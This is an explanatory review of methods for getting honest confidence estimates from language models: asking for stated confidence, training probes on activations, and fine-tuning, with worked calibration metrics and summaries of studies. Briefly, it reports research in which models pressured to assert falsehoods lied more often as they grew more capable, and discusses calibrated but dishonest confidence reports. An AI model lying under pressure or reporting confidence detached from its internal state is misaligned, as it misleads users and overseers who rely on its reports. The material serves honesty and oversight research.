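# Prompting, probing and fine-tuning as ways to get honest uncertainty from language models

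## What it means for a model to report its uncertainty honestly

Language models write wrong answers in much the same assured prose as right ones. People who rely on those answers need to know how likely each one is to be correct. Research on model confidence tries to estimate that likelihood, usually as a probability for each answer.

There are three main ways to get such a probability. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked one of their models, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The answer is Idaho, but suppose a model answers "Texas". The first and simplest way is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct. It might write "85%", which is called its stated confidence. The second is to record the numbers the model computed internally while processing the question and feed them to a small separate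 classifier, called a probe, which outputs a probability that "Texas" is right. The third is to train the model further, on many questions with graded answers, until the confidence it writes comes closer to how often it is right.

### Tokens, activations and fine-tuning

Models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. As Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vectors so that they carry more information about how the tokens relate to one another. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations, which a probe takes as input.

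The model uses the output of its last layer to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because the choice is random, the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Answer consistency is how often those answers agree in meaning.

Token probabilities measure how likely a model is to use a particular wording, so they can understate its confidence in a claim. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that when a claim has many paraphrases, each one may have a low probability. For example, a model could split its probability between "Idaho", "It was Idaho" and "The state of Idaho" even if it would never name another state. A common workaround is to show the model a proposed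 answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as its confidence.

Unlike probing, fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it computes one vector from another. Initial training sets these numbers by having the model predict huge amounts of text, and fine-tuning adjusts them for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of the desired output, such as a question with an answer and a suitable confidence level. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores the model's own outputs and makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For confidence, the score can be a proper scoring rule, one whose expected value is best when the reported probability equals the true one.

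### Honest reports and accurate reports

People who want a model to be "honest about its uncertainty" may want its reported confidence to match how often it is right, which would make the report accurate, or to match its own internal estimate, which would make the report honest.

A model's confidence reports can be honest or accurate without being both. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about obscure historical dates. A researcher samples ten answers to each question, finds that nine agree, and treats this 90% agreement as the model's internal estimate. Only 60 of the model's answers are correct, because it consistently repeats errors from its training text. If it reports 90% confidence on every question, its reports are honest but far too high. Now suppose fine-tuning has taught the model to report 60% for anything that looks like a question about dates. Its reports are accurate over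 the whole set because they match its success rate, but they aren't honest, because they no longer depend on its internal state. It would report 60% even for a date on which its ten answers disagreed widely.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call the errors in the first situation "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them. Lin and colleagues were describing the second situation when they wrote that "calibration is compatible with a certain kind of dishonesty", since a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a well-calibrated person.

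*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguished truthfulness, which is whether a system's statements match the world, from honesty, which is whether they match what the system believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately. They asked a model neutral questions to establish its belief, pressured it to assert something false, and compared the answers. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A more knowledgeable model is therefore not necessarily a more honest one, though these tests concern flat assertions under pressure to lie, so the results do not carry over directly to probabilities.

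Much of the literature on confidence still conflates the standards. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sets "honesty alignment" as its goal and defines it as confidence equal to expected accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues use honesty as an umbrella term for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. In *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025) found that some works even use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably.

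Accuracy matters most to someone deciding whether to act on an answer. Honesty matters more for oversight, because people can find out when a model's internal state is wrong if the model reports that state faithfully. Honesty may also be easier to achieve. Yona and colleagues argue that matching words to an internal state is feasible in principle because the model contains everything needed to do it, whereas matching the world requires the model to detect its own false beliefs. Training can aim at either. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model to hedge according to how much its own sampled answers vary, so the training target comes from the model's behaviour instead of an answer key.

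The honest standard is hard to apply because nobody can look up a model's internal estimate. Keeling and Street think it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of belief, and they warn that existing techniques might fail to measure them even if they exist. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Researchers therefore have to choose a measurable stand-in. Yona and colleagues define confidence in an answer as one minus the share of resampled answers that contradict it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, look for what predicts a model's decision to decline a question. In all four models they analysed, stated confidence helped to predict those decisions even after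 they accounted for token probabilities. From the models' activations, they concluded that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of a richer internal signal.

Whether a model's wording seems to match its confidence can depend on how that confidence is estimated. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model rate how decisive the language was in each step of a model's written reasoning, then compared the ratings with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. On a set of very hard expert questions, of which QwQ-32B answered 11% correctly, its average decisiveness was 0.55. Its average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from hidden states, 0.70 from resampling and 0.61 from token probabilities. The model's wording therefore greatly understated its confidence by the hidden-state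 estimate, but came fairly close to it by the token-probability estimate.

These levels are only roughly comparable, because the scores describe steps of reasoning rather than final answers and the token-based score depends on an arbitrary rescaling. The rank correlations don't depend on that rescaling, but they also differ. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-based estimate and 0.10 with resampling. So a claim that a model reports its uncertainty honestly is incomplete without the internal measure used to judge it.

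Reading a model's activations also does not show whether it reports its uncertainty honestly. A probe trained to predict correct answers gives the best available estimate of accuracy from those activations, but the model may not use that information when it answers or states its confidence.

### Scoring confidence against correctness

The accurate standard is easier to define precisely, because the answers can be graded. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

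A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and two forecasters each estimate the probability that each answer is correct. Forecaster A always says 60%. Forecaster B says 95% for 60 of the answers, of which 51 are correct, and 25% for the other 40, of which 9 are correct.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

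ECE = Σ (share of answers in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Forecaster A has a single bin with no gap, so A's ECE is 0. B's ECE is 0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.225 − 0.25| = 0.07. Lower is better, so A does better than B on this measure.

The Brier score doesn't use bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. B's total over the 100 answers is 51 × 0.05² + 9 × 0.95² + 9 × 0.75² + 31 × 0.25² = 15.25, which gives a mean of 0.1525. Lower is again better, so this time B has the better score, even though its nine confident errors account for more than half of its total.

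AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures discrimination alone. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect answer are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. Here there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 possible pairs. B ranks 1,581 of them correctly and ties on 738, so its AUROC is (1,581 + 369) / 2,400 = 0.8125. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip.

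The Brier score reacts to both calibration and discrimination, and a decomposition from weather forecasting separates them. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply it to language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average over bins of the squared calibration gap, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared difference between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, and it is high when the forecaster has sorted the answers into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here) and is the same for both forecasters.

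| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.07 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.1525 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.00625 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09375 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 0.8125 |

B is the more useful forecaster. A person who keeps only the 60 answers that B marked 95% will be right 85% of the time, and checking the other 40 by hand will catch 31 of B's 40 errors. A gives every answer the same score, so its scores can't help a person decide which answers to keep or check. B's miscalibration is also easy to correct. With enough graded answers of the same kind, a user can relabel 95% as 85% and 25% as 22.5%, which brings ECE to zero and the Brier score down to about 0.146. Relabelling cannot help A, because all its answers would still share one score.

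Real models can behave like Forecaster A. In small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had about half the ECE of answer consistency (0.037 against 0.070) but also about half its resolution, because it clustered near the average success rate. ECE also depends on the binning. For the probes in the same study, it was 0.050 with 15 bins and 0.034 with 10. A low ECE on its own is therefore weak evidence that a confidence score is useful.

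Yona and colleagues simulated a model with near-perfect calibration, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce wrong answers to 5% of all questions by declining the doubtful ones, the model had to give up 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at about 0.95 or higher. The exact figures depend on the simulated distributions, but an AUROC in the 0.7s leaves many errors mixed in with the correct answers.

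### Asking a model whether it knows: the 2022 experiments

Many later studies build on experiments that Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in 2022. The team worked mainly with models trained only to predict text, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters.

They began with multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which avoided the paraphrase problem because each option corresponded to a single token. In this format, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. This was a warning sign, because a model can compare options without being able to judge any one of them alone.

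The researchers therefore turned to single answers. They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability the model assigns to "(A)" P(True). This is a form of asking, although the number is a token probability rather than something the model writes. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. With twenty examples, the calibration became reasonable. On short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Answers that scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general. The models found it harder to judge their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model finds its own mistakes plausible.

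In the other half of the work, they trained a model to predict whether it would get a question right before it proposed an answer. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were correct, the training data included the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small output layer to predict P(IK) and fine-tuned the whole model along with it, so the method looks like a probe but is a form of fine-tuning. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and set that version aside. A few months earlier, Lin and colleagues had trained a model to state its confidence this way for arithmetic.

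On new trivia questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Results on other tasks were mixed. The predictor trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on mathematical word problems and 0.606 on guessing the last word of a passage. The arithmetic result shows why one metric is not enough. The predictor put the questions in nearly the right order but gave them the wrong probabilities, so its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 once arithmetic was part of the training data.

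In this part of the study, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was 18% when it was given the rodeo question alone. When the researchers added a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, P(IK) rose to 78%, although they had trained the predictor only on questions without added text. So the predictor was responding to more than the obscurity of the topic.

The predictor could have learned which questions are hard for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two models of the same size and design that had learned from different text, and compared the predictions on questions that only one of the models answered correctly. The first model's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only the other model got right. For the second model, the figures were 0.477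 and 0.409. Both models' averages were higher on the questions they got right, but a gap of six or seven points is small when one model succeeded and the other failed. Much of what the predictors learned was probably how hard questions are in general.

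## The case for asking the model

Asking a model how sure it is doesn't require the graded answers or fine-tuning used for P(IK). Anyone can do it, even when the developer keeps the weights and token probabilities private, and users see the reply in words next to the answer. Asking also avoids the paraphrase problem, because a stated 85% for "Idaho" applies to the claim however the model words it.

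These advantages would matter little if the model's stated confidence were not based on an internal estimate. The strongest case for asking therefore also claims that models estimate their own accuracy while they answer, and that asking retrieves this estimate. Recent experiments on model internals partly support that claim. It is more doubtful how closely the stated confidence matches the internal estimate.

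### Ways to ask

The main ways of asking look like this in simplified form:

| Format | Sample wording |
| --- | --- |
| Percentage | "Give your answer and the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is correct." |
| Verbal label | "Give your answer and rate it: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely or almost no chance." |
| Several candidates | "Give your four best guesses and the probability that each one is correct." |
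| Repeated asking | The percentage wording, sent five times; software then combines the replies. |
| Answer or pass | "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3 and a pass scores 0. Answer or pass." |
| Practice rounds | "Here are 50 questions you answered earlier, with your confidence, the correct answers and your scores. Use them to adjust your confidence on this question." |

Percentages can be used directly, but verbal labels first have to be translated into numbers. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested two ways of doing this. The first used the values that 123 people had given such phrases in a survey. The second used the model's actual success rate when it chose each label, which requires graded answers.

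One method asks the model to list several guesses with a probability for each, and counts only the most probable guess as its answer. The idea comes from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives.

Asking a model the same question several times makes use of the randomness in sampling. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) collected five replies to each question and took the most common answer. They then divided the total confidence of the replies that gave that answer by the total for all five. If four replies give "Idaho" at 80%, 90%, 80% and 70%, and one gives "Texas" at 90%, the result is 320/410, or 78%.

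With this formula, five replies that all give "Idaho" at 20% produce a result of 100%, because only each answer's share of the total matters. This is closer to weighted answer consistency than to an average of what the model stated. A plain average that counts the "Texas" reply as zero would give 64% in the first case and 20% in the second.

With an answer-or-pass prompt, the model doesn't have to state a number. Under the wording above, a model that is right with probability p gains p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) points makes answering worthwhile only when confidence is above t. Asking the same question with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points can therefore show whether the model's confidence is above or below 50%, 75% and 90%, provided the model takes the penalties into account. Kumaran, Daw and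 colleagues found that stated confidence helped to predict when models declined a question. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that models adjust their cut-off to match the penalties.

### Better than sampling, but still too high

Most models that the public uses are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This encourages a model to concentrate its probability on the preferred answer instead of spreading it in proportion to how likely each answer is to be right. Tian and colleagues confirmed in Llama 2 70B that such training generally made token probabilities less well calibrated. They then tested whether stated confidence was better calibrated in five models trained this way: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and the chat version of Llama 2 70B.

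Many of these models did not reveal their token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by sampling. They drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. Their well-known result, that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, is therefore strictly a comparison with answer consistency. For GPT-4, the ECE on trivia, science exam questions and questions about common misconceptions was:

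| Source of confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| Verbal label, survey values | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |
| Verbal label, fitted values | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Stated confidence beat sampling on all three datasets. The advantage was less consistent for Llama 2, and Claude 1 did worse on science when it stated a probability (0.265 against 0.216).

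Listing four guesses improved GPT-4's calibration a lot on the two harder sets and slightly worsened it on trivia, where the model had little overconfidence to remove. Listing more guesses didn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. On science questions, the accuracy of the answers kept, averaged over all possible confidence cut-offs, fell from 0.843 with one guess to 0.815 with four. The extra guesses seem to lower the model's confidence generally rather than improve its sense of which answers are wrong.

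In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared strategies for eliciting confidence and found persistent overconfidence. This is compatible with the finding of Tian and colleagues, who made a relative claim. GPT-4's score of 0.350 on common misconceptions is poor, but better than the score it was compared with.

Small models can be far worse. Hobelsberger and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school maths problems, where it got 65% right but stated an average confidence of 98.8%. Its AUROC was 0.548, close to chance. Asking five times raised AUROC to 0.736 and gave a similar gain on reading comprehension (0.573 to 0.746), but AUROC fell slightly on trivia and on yes/no questions. Repeated asking adds information about how much the answers vary, so it can improve the ranking where rewording alone often doesn't. However, the calibration figures for repeated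 asking on the maths problems are unreliable. The study reports 47% average confidence, 78% accuracy and an ECE of 0.145, but ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which is 0.31 here.

Newer models can be compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale AI, a data company, runs a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, but the company also stresses calibration error, which it computes from each model's stated confidence. It uses the root-mean-square error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

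On such a hard test, accuracy and calibration error are closely linked. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly and always states 90% confidence has an error of 70 points. If its accuracy rises to 50%, the error falls to 40 points, even though the model still states 90% every time. A falling error on this leaderboard therefore doesn't by itself show that models have become better at judging their own answers. The prompting experiments all used smaller or older models, so their figures show how the methods behave but can't tell us how well calibrated the best models of 2026 are.

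### Practice rounds and step-by-step reasoning

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, tried to correct overconfidence by showing a model its own record. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions about common misconceptions. In each round it picks an option and states a confidence c, and the software scores it:

Score if correct = 30 × log₂(4c)

Score if wrong = 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

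A guess at 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a correct answer gains 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a correct answer gains 60 and a wrong one loses 187. This is a proper scoring rule, so a model scores highest on average when it states its confidence honestly. A model with a 70% chance of being right can expect to gain about 19 points if it states 70%, gain about 13 if it states 90%, and lose about 14 if it states 99%.

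The software then writes a transcript of the game, with the model's answer, its confidence, the correct option and the score for every round, plus a running verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." It puts this transcript before each new question and adds an instruction to think step by step. The model's parameters never change. The game needs an answer key, although Fang and colleagues describe the method as needing no labelled calibration set. The key can be short, since ten rounds worked about as well as 50. The practice questions don't have to match the task, and the researchers used the same game for academic questions, trivia and maths.

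They also tested the two ingredients separately. These are the averages over four models and three sets of questions:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request for a percentage | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Practice rounds only | 0.626 | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 0.774 | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for most of the improvement in ECE, and it seems to work mainly by making the answers more accurate. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B got 12.8% of the maths problems right and had an ECE of 0.833. Reasoning raised its accuracy to 85.1% and lowered its ECE to 0.133. One would expect these numbers from a model that stated a confidence in the high 90s both times.

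In the two models whose accuracy hardly changed, reasoning made ECE slightly worse, from 0.101 to 0.105 in o3-mini and from 0.159 to 0.179 in gpt-oss-20B. Tian and colleagues had also found that step-by-step explanations did not noticeably improve calibration in GPT-3.5.

Practice rounds lowered ECE in those two models, to 0.080 and 0.149. But AUROC also fell, from 0.720 to 0.684 and from 0.721 to 0.692, so the models' confidence became better calibrated overall but slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

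The scoring rule probably matters less than the feedback. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that awards c − 0.25 points for a correct answer and deducts the same amount for a wrong one. This rule isn't strictly proper, although they call it that. A model with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.4 × (c − 0.25), which keeps rising with c, so it scores best by stating the highest confidence allowed. Even so, average ECE was only 0.011 worse under this rule. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the model responds more to the record of its past overconfidence than to the incentives.

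### Where the number comes from

Prompting experiments can't show whether a model had an estimate before anyone asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated this by changing a model's activations and observing the effect on its stated confidence. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model with public weights. They showed it a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and instructions to choose, without any reasoning, one of ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The resulting ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

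The line break matters because its activations depend only on the text up to that point, not on the request for a rating that follows. If the model forms its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should not shift the rating systematically.

The researchers began with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the model's activations. To get the vector, they averaged the activations for 25 answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference could not simply reflect whether an answer was right. Adding this vector at the line break raised the model's ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect peaked at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating, had its peak effect at later layers, 30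 to 35. Steering one token after the line break had no effect.

The researchers next used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to drive the rating. They took answers the model had rated highly and replaced the input vectors for the answer with averages from other trials, which dropped the ratings to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer. At layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the activations at the next token instead recovered none.

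These results don't rule out that the line break stores the answer itself and the model judges it later. To test this, the researchers took the line-break activations from a question with a low rating and inserted them while the model was rating an answer to a different question that it had originally rated highly. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised a low rating. Swaps between questions with similar ratings caused only the general disruption that any foreign activations would. The swapped activations therefore carried at least some information about confidence.

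The last experiment traced the information's route by blocking connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the direct connections from the question and answer to the last token changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the connection from the line break to the last token changed about 21%. Blocking the connection from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. So the information seems to flow from the answer to the line break and from there to the rating. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the last token had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens in between.

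Patching and swapping gave similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Magistral, however, wiping the line-break activations made no difference. Information about confidence had also built up along the written reasoning, so the model could retrieve it from there.

Kumaran and colleagues then checked whether the stored signal was just a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, such as their average, their minimum and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in the model's stated confidence. Adding the line-break activations from layer 40 explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, and not only how probable its tokens were.

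That signal may be richer without being more accurate. The average token log-probability separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the 0.71 for the stated ratings. The extra 38% could be partly knowledge about the answer and partly bias. Layer 40 is well past the layers where interventions at the line break had their largest effects, so the model may not use everything the regression found there. The evidence that confidence forms before the request is stronger, because it comes from several interventions with controls.

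### How much of the signal reaches the user

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) reported less encouraging results. The study tested 30 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on ten tasks, eight of which had fixed answer options. On those eight, each model chose an option and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared this rating with the probability the model had assigned to its chosen option.

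The correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135, which means one measure accounts for about 2% of the variance in the other. The correlation was 0.48 when the researchers first averaged the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt, but that figure is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The other two tasks had open-ended answers, so the researchers compared the ratings with how closely five sampled answers agreed in meaning. Among ten models tuned to follow instructions, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia, but only from −0.02 to 0.25 on questions about a passage, asked in a running conversation.

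The link is weak partly because many models rate nearly every answer highly, often 8 or 10, and ratings that hardly vary can't track differences between questions. Models with more varied ratings tended to have higher correlations, but also ratings further from the option probabilities.

Changing the prompt mostly moved the ratings up or down. Zhang and colleagues put a short remark before the question for three of the models. Praise raised the average rating from 8.43 to 8.81, criticism raised it to 8.61, and even irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, raised it to 8.65. All three kinds of remark weakened the correlation between the ratings and the option probabilities, from 0.27 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Telling the model to make its confidence reflect those probabilities did not significantly change the ratings or the correlation.

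Both research teams found that stated confidence is only weakly related to token probabilities, but they interpret this in opposite ways. Kumaran and colleagues take it as a sign that the model evaluates its answers by a separate and richer process. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" that discards much of what the model's probabilities contain. Both could be right, since a model might have a detailed internal estimate but report it using only a few high numbers.

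Token probabilities are an imperfect guide to correctness, so a weak correlation with them doesn't settle whether stated confidence is reliable. Checking stated confidence against graded answers is a better test, and it gave mixed results. Instruction-tuned models, the kind most people use, had an average ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence, compared with 0.191 for models without that tuning.

Poorly calibrated ratings can still be useful for ranking. Weighted voting only requires that correct answers tend to get higher scores than incorrect ones. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by one of three verbal confidence levels raised this to 75.3%, and weighting by a score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78.3%. Asking for confidence may also have changed the answers.

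A rule such as "send anything below 80% to a person" depends on the actual values of the confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the scores on graded examples from the same task before using them this way. A user can get a stated confidence without graded examples, but needs some to find out how far to trust it.

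## The case for reading internal activations

Graded examples can be used to train a probe on a model's activations, as well as to check the model's stated confidence. Models tend to state their confidence using a few high numbers, and the probe's estimates don't depend on those numbers.

The strongest argument for probes is that a model's activations may hold evidence of error that does not appear in its text. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) argued that a model needs to represent whether statements are true to predict text well, because the truth of a statement affects what people write after it. For example, a text that says the Sun orbits the Earth is likely to go on to call this an old misconception.

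The model can still write false statements, because it picks one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 the opening "Pluto is the smallest", it continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. The opening sounds natural because Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true sentences begin that way. Signs of an error could therefore appear in the activations after the model has produced words it can't change.

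Reading those signs takes almost no extra compute once the probe is trained. The model computes its activations anyway, and a simple probe adds a few thousand multiplications to the billions it performs for each token. By contrast, measuring answer consistency typically requires generating five to ten answers to every question.

### How to build a correctness probe

The usual probe is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability. The steps are:

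1. Have the model answer several hundred questions or more, of the kind on which people will use the probe.
2. Grade each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, using an answer key, software tests or a second model that compares the answer with the key.
3. Run the model on each question and answer, and save the activations at a chosen token for every layer under consideration.
4. Split the questions into training, validation and test sets. All answers to one question should go into the same set, or the probe may score well just by recognising the question.
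5. Fit one probe per layer on the training set.
6. Keep the layer whose probe does best on the validation set.
7. Measure that probe's AUROC and calibration on the test set.

For a vector of activations h, the probe computes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here p is the predicted probability that the answer is correct, w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. If the weighted sum w · h + b is 0, the probability is 50%. A sum of 1.4 gives about 80%, and −1.4 gives about 20%.

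Fitting means finding the w and b that minimise this loss over the training answers, where z is the grade:

Loss = −Σ [z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum is a proper scoring rule, so the fit favours calibrated probabilities, not just a good ranking. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a few hundred training answers perfectly and then fail on new ones.

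Middle to later layers often work best, as *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) found in models with seven to eight billion parameters. Choosing the layer by its test score would inflate the result, because one of dozens of layers may do well by luck. If the probe is overconfident on validation data, the user can refit just the constant and an overall scaling factor, which corrects the probabilities without changing the ranking.

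*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used this method to predict, before Qwen3-4B had written any code, whether it would solve a programming task. The model's first attempt passed the tests on 40.1% of 444 tasks. Di Cicco recorded 2,560 activations in each of the last eight layers, at the last token of each prompt. He split the tasks at random 50 times, each time using 80% to choose the layer and fit the probe, and the remaining 20% to test it.

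The average AUROC was 0.881. Prompt length alone reached 0.657, so the probe may have been partly measuring length. Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of length from every activation and refitted the probe, which still reached 0.842. The probe may respond to other signs of a hard problem in the prompt, and the study covers only one small model. It also reports only ranking performance, so the probe's calibration is unknown.

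An early warning would be useful here because retrying rarely helped. Of the 266 tasks the model failed at first, it solved only 20 in up to four more attempts, even though it saw the error messages. A system could instead send tasks with low scores straight to a stronger model.

### Which token to read

A probe on the last prompt token estimates the model's chance of success on a question, much like P(IK). Its input activations are the same whether the model goes on to write "Idaho" or "Texas", so it can't distinguish a correct sampled answer from a wrong one to the same question.

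To judge a particular answer, the probe has to read activations from the response. Orgad and colleagues located the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They compared probes at different tokens with methods based on the model's output. These are some of the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B:

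| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, last prompt token | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last response token | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe, answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Lowest token score, whole response | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Lowest token score, answer only | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
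| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Token scores, the raw numbers from which the model computes token probabilities, also became more useful when Orgad and colleagues looked only at the answer. Part of the probe's advantage therefore comes from focusing on the answer, and on Llama the rest was modest. Finding the answer also takes an extra step, since they used another language model to extract it.

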